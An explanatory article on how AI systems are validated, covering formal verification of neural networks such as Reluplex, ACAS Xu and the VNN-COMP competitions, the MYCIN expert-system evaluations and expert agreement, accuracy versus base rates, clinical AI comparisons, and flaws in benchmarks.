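Verifiers based on satisfiability search for an input that breaks the property. Finding one gives engineers a failure they can reproduce, while showing that none exists proves the property.

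Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, searches this way. For each ReLU, it stores the value before negative sums become 0 and the value after, and it temporarily allows the two to be inconsistent. Suppose it has to find out whether $y$ can reach 0.5 in the two-unit network. It could start with both inputs at 0, which makes $y$ equal to 0. It then raises $y$ to 0.5, which means that $h_1$ must also be 0.5. This is inconsistent with $x_1 - x_2$, which is still 0, so the program raises $x_1$ to 0.5. All the values are now consistent, which shows that $y$ can reach 0.5, and the program did not have to split any cases.

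If the question is whether $y$ can reach 1.5, no series of repairs will succeed, and the program has to split. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the ranges of other units, many of which turn out to be always on or always off. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

### Reluplex and ACAS Xu

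Katz and colleagues tried their program on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a concern because certified aircraft computers have limited memory. They replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and the two speeds. Earlier verifiers of this kind had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units.

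Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which can't rule out a bad answer somewhere between them. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Time for the settled cases |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit (lower scores are better) | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
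| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With the other aircraft directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 8 hours |
| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the 1 network tested | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | No answer for the 1 network tested | – |
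| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network tested | 11 hours |

The two false properties are the most interesting results. The last one exposed a real fault, an input for which the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had already suggested this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For the 35 networks, however, the property was dropped because their tendency to repeat their previous advice was later judged acceptable. A verifier can only show that a network violates a property, and people have to decide which of the two is wrong.

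These proofs are about advice, and they don't show that aircraft following the advice will avoid each other. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with earlier work on that question. They calculated with rounded numbers to save time and monitored the rounding errors, but couldn't guarantee that the errors never affected a result.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. The 2026 results list 13 tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The third-place tool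 solved 79%. α,β-CROWN combines straight-line bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

A solved problem is one where the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample. The winner produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results varied a lot between sets of problems:

| Set of problems | Weights and other parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
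|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Sentences put to chatbots | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The ACAS Xu problems are now easy. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winner often needed only about two seconds. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017, but the methods have clearly improved too.

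The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but size alone doesn't determine the difficulty. A problem is easy, even in a huge network, if the bounds fix most of the units as on or off. Some questions about VGGNet-16 let only a single pixel vary. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGGNet-16, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs, and the organisers of that set had removed the easiest questions.

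Memory also limits the verification of large networks. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong proposes splitting the verification of a network into a series of smaller problems, with assumptions about what passes between them. In a trial with 7 networks and 140 properties, this method solved nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing verifiers.

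The 94% figure doesn't measure the chance that a verifier will succeed on a new network, because the entrants propose many of the problems and vote on which ones count towards the main score. The winning team helped propose 7 of the 24 problem sets. The winner solved only 38 of 60 problems in a set that one of the organisers built from networks known to be hard to verify.

### Errors in the verifiers

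A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, which its developer blamed partly on a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and the winner gave one.

A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network on it. In the competition, the judges notice a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so some sets contain problems with known answers. For one of them, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester generated 100 logic formulas, half of which had a solution, and converted them into networks. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find. The winner gave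 its one wrong answer on SoundnessBench, which its team had proposed.

The transformer set lacked such safeguards. ACT, a tool that came tenth overall, reported that it had proved all 200 properties in the set, while the winner proved only 123. But the set's designers had removed nearly all the cases with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition's scores therefore can't establish whether ACT's result is a real advance or the product of a bug.

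Most verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so even a flawless verifier may analyze a slightly different function from the one that runs. In the two-unit network, $y$ is never more than 1 in exact arithmetic, yet rounding could make a computer output 1.0000001. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance for this, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The 2026 rules are stricter about counterexamples, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

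*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing methods for verifying networks can't certify that the software implementing them is free of faults. It presents 912 test problems written in the programming language C, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, so that verifiers can account for the software's rounded arithmetic. These networks are far smaller than the largest ones in VNN-COMP. A proof about a trained network doesn't automatically apply to a converted version of it. This matters for cases like Daedalean's landing aid, where engineers convert the network for the aircraft's computer after training it.

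### The Verified AI programme

Checking a network against a property is only part of what a user would want to know. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, considered what it would take to verify a whole system that contains learned components. A formal verifier needs three things: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property. For ACAS Xu these are a network of 300 units, a range for each of five numbers, and a comparison of scores. For a car in rush-hour traffic, all three are much harder to supply. Seshia and colleagues describe five challenges and propose an answer to each:

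| Challenge | Why it is hard | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the environment | Nobody can list everything that matters in city traffic, and a model in which anything can happen produces mostly false alarms | Work out which assumptions the system depends on, monitor them in use, and collect data to improve the model |
| Specifying the property | Nobody has a mathematical definition of how a person looks in a picture | Specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of the learned component |
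| Modelling systems that learn | Networks are large and complicated, and some change as new data arrive | Replace the network with a simpler abstraction, and use learning methods that explain their predictions |
| Building the tools | Most verifiers answer yes-or-no questions, but engineers also need measurements and realistic test data | Develop randomised methods, and methods that give numerical answers |
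| Designing for correctness from the start | No theory explains how to combine learned and ordinary components safely | Train components against a program that looks for violations, and add checks during use |

VNN-COMP shows that the tools have improved enormously since then, at least for yes-or-no questions about frozen networks.

There has also been some progress on the last challenge, as developers can now train networks in a way that makes them easier to verify. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten classes. One network classified 83.5% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the test pictures, a verifier could also prove that changing each pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range would not alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures for a similar network were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary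 networks can classify more than 95% of these pictures correctly, so developers who want proofs currently have to give up a lot of accuracy.

The first two challenges have turned out to be the most stubborn, and they are connected.

### Properties for perception and language

A common objection to proving properties of trained networks is that nobody can write down the properties that matter most. Engineers can specify that a controller should not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, because its inputs include distance and angle, but they can't write a similar specification for a camera system that should detect every moose, because its inputs are only pixels. Seshia and colleagues accept most of this objection and write that specifying some learned components may be impossible.

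Researchers usually prove robustness instead. They prove that, for a picture with a known label, no small change to the pixels will alter the network's answer. This rules out adversarial examples close to that picture, but it doesn't cover a moose in a different pose, and the changes it covers are often tiny. In one set of VNN-COMP problems, a robot's camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees, which is much less than a real robot's camera will move. The winner proved 93 of the 100 properties in that set.

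For some tasks, it is possible to verify properties about perception, not only about pixels. For another VNN-COMP set, researchers at Stony Brook University trained one network to generate pictures of a car at a given distance and another to estimate the distance from the picture. They joined the two into a network with only five inputs, the distance and four numbers that vary the scene. Each property requires the estimate to be close to the true distance. The winner proved 8 of the 21 properties, found counterexamples to 12 and left one unsolved. The proofs cover only pictures that the first network can generate, so if it never generates a car in fog, they don't apply to cars in fog.

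Seshia and colleagues offer a more general reply, which is to specify the whole system. For example, an engineer can require a self-driving car to keep a minimum distance from every object without mentioning pixels. This is a good answer to the objection as stated, but a proof would still have to relate objects on the road to camera images. If the network misses the moose, the rest of the car may not detect that it is too close. The difficulty of defining a moose has therefore moved from the property to the model of the environment.

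VNN-COMP's language problems are based on two tasks: recognising when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and screening medical questions. A language model turns variations of each sentence into lists of 30 numbers, and each problem is to determine whether a small network correctly classifies every point in the smallest box around a group of these lists. As the table above shows, the network misclassified at least one point in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Some of these failures may not matter, because a box can contain points that correspond to no sentence. However, a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The proofs also cover only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. The language model that produces the numbers remains unverified, and nothing in the competition comes close to proving a property of a chatbot's own answers.

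The objection therefore holds for most of what people want from cameras and chatbots. It is much weaker for controllers and networks that replace lookup tables, where the inputs are physical quantities and engineers often know what they want.

### AI-written proofs

With ordinary software, the problem has long been that people had to write the proofs by hand. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software more to this labor than to any gap in the theory. As an example of what is possible, it cites CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness that has been in development for about 20 years.

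AI can now do much of this work. In *Harnessing Code Agents*, general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex outperform systems built specifically for writing proofs. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes using Claude Code to prove the correctness of one step of CertiCoq, another verified compiler. The researchers gave it general guidance and reviewed the proofs, but rarely had to explain the reasoning. Since a separate checker examines every step, it doesn't matter whether a person or a program wrote the proof.

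Someone still has to specify what the software should do. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) notes that writing specifications and writing proofs both take immense effort, but it automates only the proofs. If the library's specification omits children, an AI can quickly produce a valid proof that the program meets the specification, even if the program fines children incorrectly.

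AI saves a different kind of work when the proofs are about neural networks, because people hardly ever wrote those by hand. Verifiers have searched for them automatically since before Reluplex, and the main requirement is computing time. An AI that writes proofs doesn't remove the $2^n$ cases, but it can write a verifier. Two researchers at Stony Brook spent two months building vibecheck with Claude Code, and it came second in VNN-COMP 2026. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and gave no wrong answers. Two months is much less work than building a verifier used to take, but the lack of wrong answers is only test evidence that the program is sound.

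Computer-checked proofs could deal with that doubt. A verifier that has finished its search can output a certificate, such as the list of cases it used and the bounds in each. For the two-unit network, the list would have three cases. A much simpler program can then confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right, so nobody has to trust the verifier. *TorchLean* (2026) describes such a checker written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The organisers of VNN-COMP describe requiring certificates as a longer-term goal. The certificates could be very long, since Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits for the first ACAS Xu property alone.

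Another possibility is not to deploy the network at all. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that powerful networks need not be deployed directly, because developers could instead have an AI write an ordinary program together with a proof that it meets its specification. The talk reports success rates of 27% to 82%, depending on the programming language, and predicts rapid improvement. This approach could work well for flight-control tables and library fines, but detecting a moose still has no specification to prove a program against.

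## Judging a system by its performance on cases

Almost anyone can recognize a moose in a photograph, even though nobody can define one in terms of pixels. Engineers can therefore collect photographs, ask people which ones contain a moose, and count how often a neural network's answers match theirs. The same approach works for expert systems, because a specialist who can't state all the rules for choosing an antibiotic can usually judge whether a particular prescription is sensible.

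Supporters of this approach argue that where no specification exists, agreement with good judges on fair cases is the evidence that matters. Testing on cases can reveal faults that comparing rules with one another can't. For example, if "worn" and "sound" were swapped in the waterworks' rules, a fitter would immediately object to the resulting advice. Such testing also works on any kind of system, because the judges only need to see the answers. O'Keefe and O'Leary cite a 1991 survey of expert-system developers in which running test cases was the dominant method of systematic validation. Finding good judges and fair cases is hard, as MYCIN's developers learned over three evaluations.

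### The three MYCIN evaluations

By 1973 the Stanford team had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through MYCIN, correcting the rules whenever they found a problem. The project's physicians were increasingly impressed. But critics had often faulted AI and medical computing for relying on anecdotes, so the team decided to run a formal experiment, which *The Problem of Evaluation* describes.

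Five infectious-disease physicians at Stanford reviewed 15 cases. Each ran one case through MYCIN in person and read printouts of the other 14. They judged MYCIN's decisions about whether the patient needed treatment, which organisms mattered, what those organisms were and which drugs would cover them. The approval rating was just under 75%. The evaluators complained that they couldn't get a clear sense of a patient from a printout. They also knew they were judging a computer, and seemed to hold it to a stricter standard than a human consultant. Critics added that prescribing habits differ between regions, so Stanford judges might favour a program built at Stanford.

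For the second evaluation, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited ten evaluators, five of them from outside Stanford, gave them the patients' charts, and paid them a small fee. Some still took more than a year to return the forms. The developers had improved the rules considerably by then, but approval was again about 75%. The evaluators still knew that the advice came from a computer, and one doubted that it had "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is".

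MYCIN's developers had wanted most experts to approve of its advice in at least 90% of cases before anyone used it on patients. But nobody had measured how a human specialist would score, so nobody knew whether MYCIN's 75% was bad.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave human prescribers the same test as MYCIN and hid who had written each prescription. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, from a county hospital's records. The ten had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases, with no more than three viral ones. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student) prescribed from the same written summaries. The treatment the patient had actually received was the tenth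 prescription for each case.

The evaluators were eight specialists from other institutions who had published on meningitis. For each case they were to write down their own treatment and then rate the ten prescriptions, which came in random order and a standard format. They didn't know that one of the prescribers was a program. They could rate a prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Ten cases, ten prescribers and eight evaluators gave 800 ratings.

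| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most evaluators accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
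| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN's 65% was the highest of the ten scores, though on its own it would have looked like another disappointment. Its lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80, which could easily be luck. The results support the more modest conclusion that MYCIN's drug choices for these patients were about as acceptable as the specialists' and much better than the student's. *The Problem of Evaluation* later put the faculty's ratings at 70% to 80% at best, but no faculty member in the published table scored above 62.5%.

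The doctors at the county hospital never missed a treatable organism, partly because they prescribed several broad-spectrum drugs at once. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those one drug or none would have been enough. MYCIN also missed no treatable organisms, but it was more selective. A test that counted only missed organisms would have rated MYCIN and the doctors equally.

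Yu and colleagues describe the small number of cases as the main limitation. They kept it small because each evaluator had to study ten complicated patients and rate 100 prescriptions. They chose hard and varied cases instead of consecutive admissions, which made the test more demanding. They expected more agreement in ordinary practice, so the 65% is not an estimate of how often MYCIN would satisfy specialists there.

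### The gold standard

A gold standard is the accepted right answer against which evaluators judge a system's output. For a new blood test for liver disease, it can be the result of a biopsy. *The Problem of Evaluation* considers two possible gold standards for MYCIN, the organism that the laboratory eventually finds and the patient's recovery, and rejects both. A program may sensibly cover the four most likely organisms, and the cause may still be a fifth that no expert expected. Some patients die despite the best treatment, and others recover despite the wrong one. The team therefore counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with experts who had the same information, even if they were all wrong.

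This standard is only as good as the agreement between the experts. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the 800 ratings to measure that agreement. Across all possible pairs of evaluators, the two agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1% of the time on average. Of the 100 prescriptions, 53 had no two-thirds majority for or against them.

Even 59.1% makes the agreement sound better than it was, because people who give their verdicts at random also agree quite often. The evaluators accepted 428 of the 800 prescriptions they rated, or 53.5%. Two people who accepted prescriptions at that rate without reading them would agree in a proportion

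$$p_e = 0.535^2 + 0.465^2 \approx 0.502$$

of cases. O'Keefe and O'Leary recommend a statistic called kappa, which corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the MYCIN evaluators it comes to about 0.18, which is very low for eight authorities on the same disease.

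Letsinger looked for an explanation of the evaluators' disagreement that would allow the group to correct the data. Evaluators rejected treatments identical to their own 15 times, and 22 times they gave different verdicts on identical treatments for the same patient, but these contradictions affected only 37 of the 800 ratings. The disagreement wasn't concentrated in a few odd cases or prescribers, and differences in strictness didn't explain it. There were only slight signs of rival schools of thought.

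Letsinger also treated the evaluators' own prescriptions as entries in the test. The other evaluators accepted them 69.9% of the time on average, well short of 90%. Even that figure may be inflated, because the evaluators could look at the ten prescriptions before writing their own.

In one case, MYCIN and four of the eight evaluators prescribed penicillin for meningococcal meningitis. The other four wanted a second drug as well until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they rated penicillin alone as unacceptable. Because the panel was evenly split, MYCIN's prescription did not receive majority approval.

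Cases like these have no single right answer to measure against. An approval score means little until the same judges have rated good practitioners on the same cases, and even then it can only show that the system is as good as those practitioners. If the specialists share a mistaken belief, a system that imitates them will still score well. Disagreement among the judges also makes the test less sensitive, because if they split evenly on every prescription, good and bad prescribers will all score about 50%.

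Relying on a single expert avoids the disagreement but is no safer. O'Keefe and O'Leary mention a personnel selection system that one of them helped to develop. In several test cases the system disagreed with the earlier human decision, and the expert turned out to have missed or misread something. An automatic comparison with the human decisions would have marked the system wrong in these cases.

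### Accuracy and base rates

O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a claim such as "90% correct" may be meaningless, because it depends on which cases the testers chose. Their example is a system that predicts which firms will go bankrupt. In a typical year, about 95% to 98% of US firms did not go bankrupt, so a program that always answers "survives" would be right that often without identifying any bankruptcies.

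Suppose that 30 of 1,000 firms will fail, and compare this program with one that examines the accounts:

| | Always answers "survives" | Examines the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Failing firms caught | 0 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Sound firms wrongly flagged | 0 of 970 | 50 of 970 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 94% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.37 |

The program that examines the accounts is less accurate, but it is the only one a bank would find useful. Kappa ranks the two programs correctly because it excludes agreement that comes from the rarity of bankruptcy.

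Testers can also change the mix of cases. With equal numbers of failing and sound firms, the useless program's accuracy drops to 50%, but the other program's warnings look more reliable than they are. On 500 firms of each kind, that program would give about 333 correct warnings and 26 false ones, so 93% would be correct. Among the original 1,000 firms, only 20 of its 70 warnings, or 29%, are correct. It is safer to report the share of failing firms caught and the share of sound firms wrongly flagged, since neither depends on how many firms of each kind are in the test.

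How well a system must perform depends on how serious its mistakes would be. O'Keefe and O'Leary distinguish the builder's risk of rejecting a valid system from the user's risk of accepting an invalid one. A high user's risk was acceptable for XCON, which configured computers for the manufacturer Digital, because people had done that job erratically. They want the user's risk to be virtually zero for medical systems, and showing that it is takes far more cases than a panel of experts could rate.

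Past outcomes can also be unfair test cases because an expert's predictions may have influenced them. If a bank's expert predicts that a company will do badly and the bank withdraws its support, the company may fail partly because of the prediction. A system that copies the expert will then get credit for predicting the failure.

### Blind tests with generated cases

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge sees answers from a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the version used to validate software, which is closer to the last MYCIN evaluation, outside experts rate the answers without knowing who gave them, and don't have to guess which came from the machine. O'Keefe and O'Leary consider this the most appropriate method for many expert systems, particularly when experts differ. But it takes a lot of expert time, and somebody has to put all the answers into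 a common form, so developers usually do it once, shortly before release.

Real cases may be scarce, or may all be of the same common kind. *Towards Validation of Rule-Based Systems* (Knauf, Philippow and colleagues, 2000) proposes generating test cases from the rules. A program works out which inputs each output depends on, and the input values at which the output can change. For example, if the waterworks' rules count vibration as high above 0.80, readings just below and just above 0.80 are worth testing, and most others are not. The program first builds a set of cases meant to be nearly as good as trying every input, then reduces it to a size experts can manage.

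The experts and the system all solve every case. Someone then removes the names and shuffles the solutions, and the experts rate all of them, including their own, and state how certain they are. The method also estimates each expert's competence on each case. Experts lose weight if they answer "I don't know", if they give their own anonymous solution bad marks, or if their colleagues do. The system's validity on a case is the weighted average

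$$v = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, s_i\, r_i}{\sum_i c_i\, s_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the competence of expert $i$, $s_i$ is that expert's certainty and $r_i$ is the rating, all between 0 and 1.

Suppose three fitters rate the advice to repair a pump tonight. Ann accepts it, with a competence of 0.9 and a certainty of 1. Bob rejects it, with a competence of 0.8 and a certainty of 0.5. Carl also rejects it, with a competence of 0.3 and a certainty of 1. The validity is $0.9/(0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3) \approx 0.56$, although two of the three rejected the advice.

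Next, the method assigns each rule the average validity of the test cases that used it. If the experts preferred a different solution to the rule's, the method labels the rule "guilty", and a program replaces it with one or more rules that give the preferred solution. This is an advantage over the MYCIN evaluations, which produced a score but left the developers to work out what to change.

The weighting has a serious weakness, though, because it can make an expert count for less for being right. If only one fitter knows that high vibration in a new pump usually means a crooked shaft, the others may mark that fitter's solution down. Knauf and colleagues assume that the panel as a whole knows everything, even if no single member does, and the MYCIN ratings give little reason to believe this. The generated cases also depend on the existing rules. If no rule mentions a pump's age, nothing makes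 the program vary it. Their overview doesn't include a trial of the complete method.

### Held-out test sets

Developers of neural networks made testing on cases routine, because a program can compare the network's answers with the labels on examples held out of training. Eight specialists took months to rate 100 prescriptions, but a computer can score a network's answers on a million pictures overnight. But the labels are still human judgments, and a dataset that stores one label per picture does not record any disagreement among the people who labeled it.

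The score is useful as a forecast only if future cases resemble the ones in the test. The error rate in use is an average over the different kinds of case,

$$\text{error rate} = \sum_g p_g\, e_g,$$

where $p_g$ is the share of cases of kind $g$ and $e_g$ is the network's error rate on them. Suppose the waterworks' network is wrong about 2% of indoor pumps and 20% of outdoor pumps. If 90% of the test pumps are indoors, the measured error rate is 3.8%. If the company then installs the network at a site where 60% of the pumps are outdoors, the error rate there is 12.8%, although the network is exactly as good as before on each kind of pump.

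The error rates for each kind can change too. Healthy bearings in a new model of pump may vibrate more than those in the old one, so the same reading no longer indicates the same condition. Engineers can notice a change in the mix from the inputs alone, but they have to open some pumps to discover a change in the error rates.

Held-out cases normally come from the same source as the training data and share its peculiarities, such as the camera height in a collection of moose pictures. A fairer test uses cases from a different source.

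A warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did much worse on such a test. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, built a model that scores each patient's risk. One measure of such a model is the chance that it scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 on about 38,000 stays at their own hospital. At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 7% of the stays involved sepsis, so a program that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate.

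Language models also seem to do better on written cases than on real patients. *Recent advancements in artificial intelligence applications for the mitigation of antimicrobial resistance* describes a test in which six models prescribed antibiotics for short written cases with 88% to 100% accuracy. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a review, covers a trial of GPT-4 on data from 44 real patients. Its initial treatment was appropriate for 64% of them, and 16% of its recommendations were potentially harmful. The two studies mostly used different models, all of them now old, so the gap is only suggestive.

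The same review reports two sets of 100 written cases in which a model's answers matched those of specialists 51% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48. The raw agreement is lower than that among the MYCIN evaluators, but the kappa is much higher because two parties rarely give the same answer by chance when there are many possible answers.

### Blinded comparisons of AI and clinicians

In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published in *Science* a successor to the last MYCIN evaluation. They tested OpenAI's 2024 model o1 on randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. JMIR, a medical publisher, reports that they compared diagnoses at arrival, first contact with a physician, and admission. The model and two experienced physicians worked from the same electronic records, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). Other physicians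 then rated the diagnoses without knowing their source.

The medical reference service epocrates reports that, across 76 cases, o1 did as well as or better than the physicians at every stage. Its largest lead was when patients arrived, the stage at which the records contained the least information. It gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at that stage in 51 cases (67.1%), against 42 (55.3%) and 38 (50.0%) for the two physicians. A lead of nine cases over the better physician is encouraging but could partly be luck, and two physicians can't represent the whole profession. However, the test used ordinary hospital records, while the MYCIN prescribers worked from summaries prepared for their test.

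In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, points out that the study tested the model only on offering a second opinion on the diagnosis, not on making decisions in real time or managing a patient. This kind of comparison also can't show what happens when doctors use the software. O'Keefe and O'Leary suggest testing that by giving the system to one group of users and comparing them with a group that doesn't have it. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate.

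Blinded evaluators can also bias a comparison by guessing the source wrongly. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians read 62 diagnostic discussions, half by an AI system called CaBot and half by physicians writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The readers identified the source correctly only 16 times, compared with about 31 expected by chance. One reader praised the "human speech patterns" of a CaBot text and found "AI speech patterns" in the physician's. The readers also rated CaBot higher on all four measures of quality. A result so far below chance suggests that they associated CaBot's style with physicians and the physicians' style with AI. If they also preferred texts they believed to be human, this mistake raised CaBot's ratings.

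Local practice still affects the results, as it did in the 1970s. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) compares AI agents with four emergency physicians at a Chinese hospital on real cases of chest pain. Scans are cheap there and usually available within the same shift, so ordering them early is reasonable. But the comparison uses US Medicare prices, which make the physicians' approach the most expensive. Language also mattered, because translating the physicians' diagnoses into English before grading raised their scores.

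### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an answer key and a method of marking, which lets developers compare many models on the same cases. Many benchmarks resemble exams. O'Keefe and O'Leary rejected exams as a way to validate expert systems because professional exams test breadth, while most expert systems were narrow. They also noted that these exams set a minimum for entering a profession and don't measure expertise. Language models are broad enough that the first objection no longer applies, but the second still does.

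One answer was to write harder exams. The best known is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the limits of academic knowledge. University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that its makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer. When they released it in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. This filtering means the scores understate the share of expert questions these models could answer. Scores then rose by 30 percentage points in a single year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

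#### Faulty questions and answer keys

Questions this hard are also hard to mark. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to examine models' apparent mistakes on six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 308 errors whose cause the physicists found, 194 came from a faulty question or answer key, 95 from the marking, and only 19 from the model. One marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the key had the equivalent $\sqrt{6}P/18$. A question about the energy of a magnetic system didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. A well-posed physics problem, unlike the choice of a drug for meningitis, has a definite right answer, so a gold standard ought to be easy to get.

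Some of the corrected scores are less convincing than others. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. But they examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier set of runs. Removing 86 failures would by itself raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%, and any faulty question that the model had "passed" by matching a wrong answer key would have stayed in. The evidence is better for CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics. The physicists examined all 50 questions regardless of the model's answers, repaired 29 and removed one, and the score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

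#### Consistency

A model with a high average can still fail unpredictably on simple tasks. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times. If $c$ of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

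$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

The family's score is the product of this figure over the four questions, which is the chance of 16 correct answers in a row. This measure is strict, since a model that makes one mistake in its 24 answers to a family scores only $5/15$, or one-third.

The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single tries, but they averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this stricter measure, with 92.4%. Small differences on single tries became large ones when all 16 answers counted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

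Arithmetic explains some of this drop. If a model had an independent 97% chance on each try, it would get 16 in a row right only 61% of the time. If it always failed on the same 3% of questions, scattered randomly over the families, it would get about 89% of the families right. The actual average is much closer to 89%, so these models' errors mostly recur on particular questions. Errors in visual perception, especially in judging positions and counting objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

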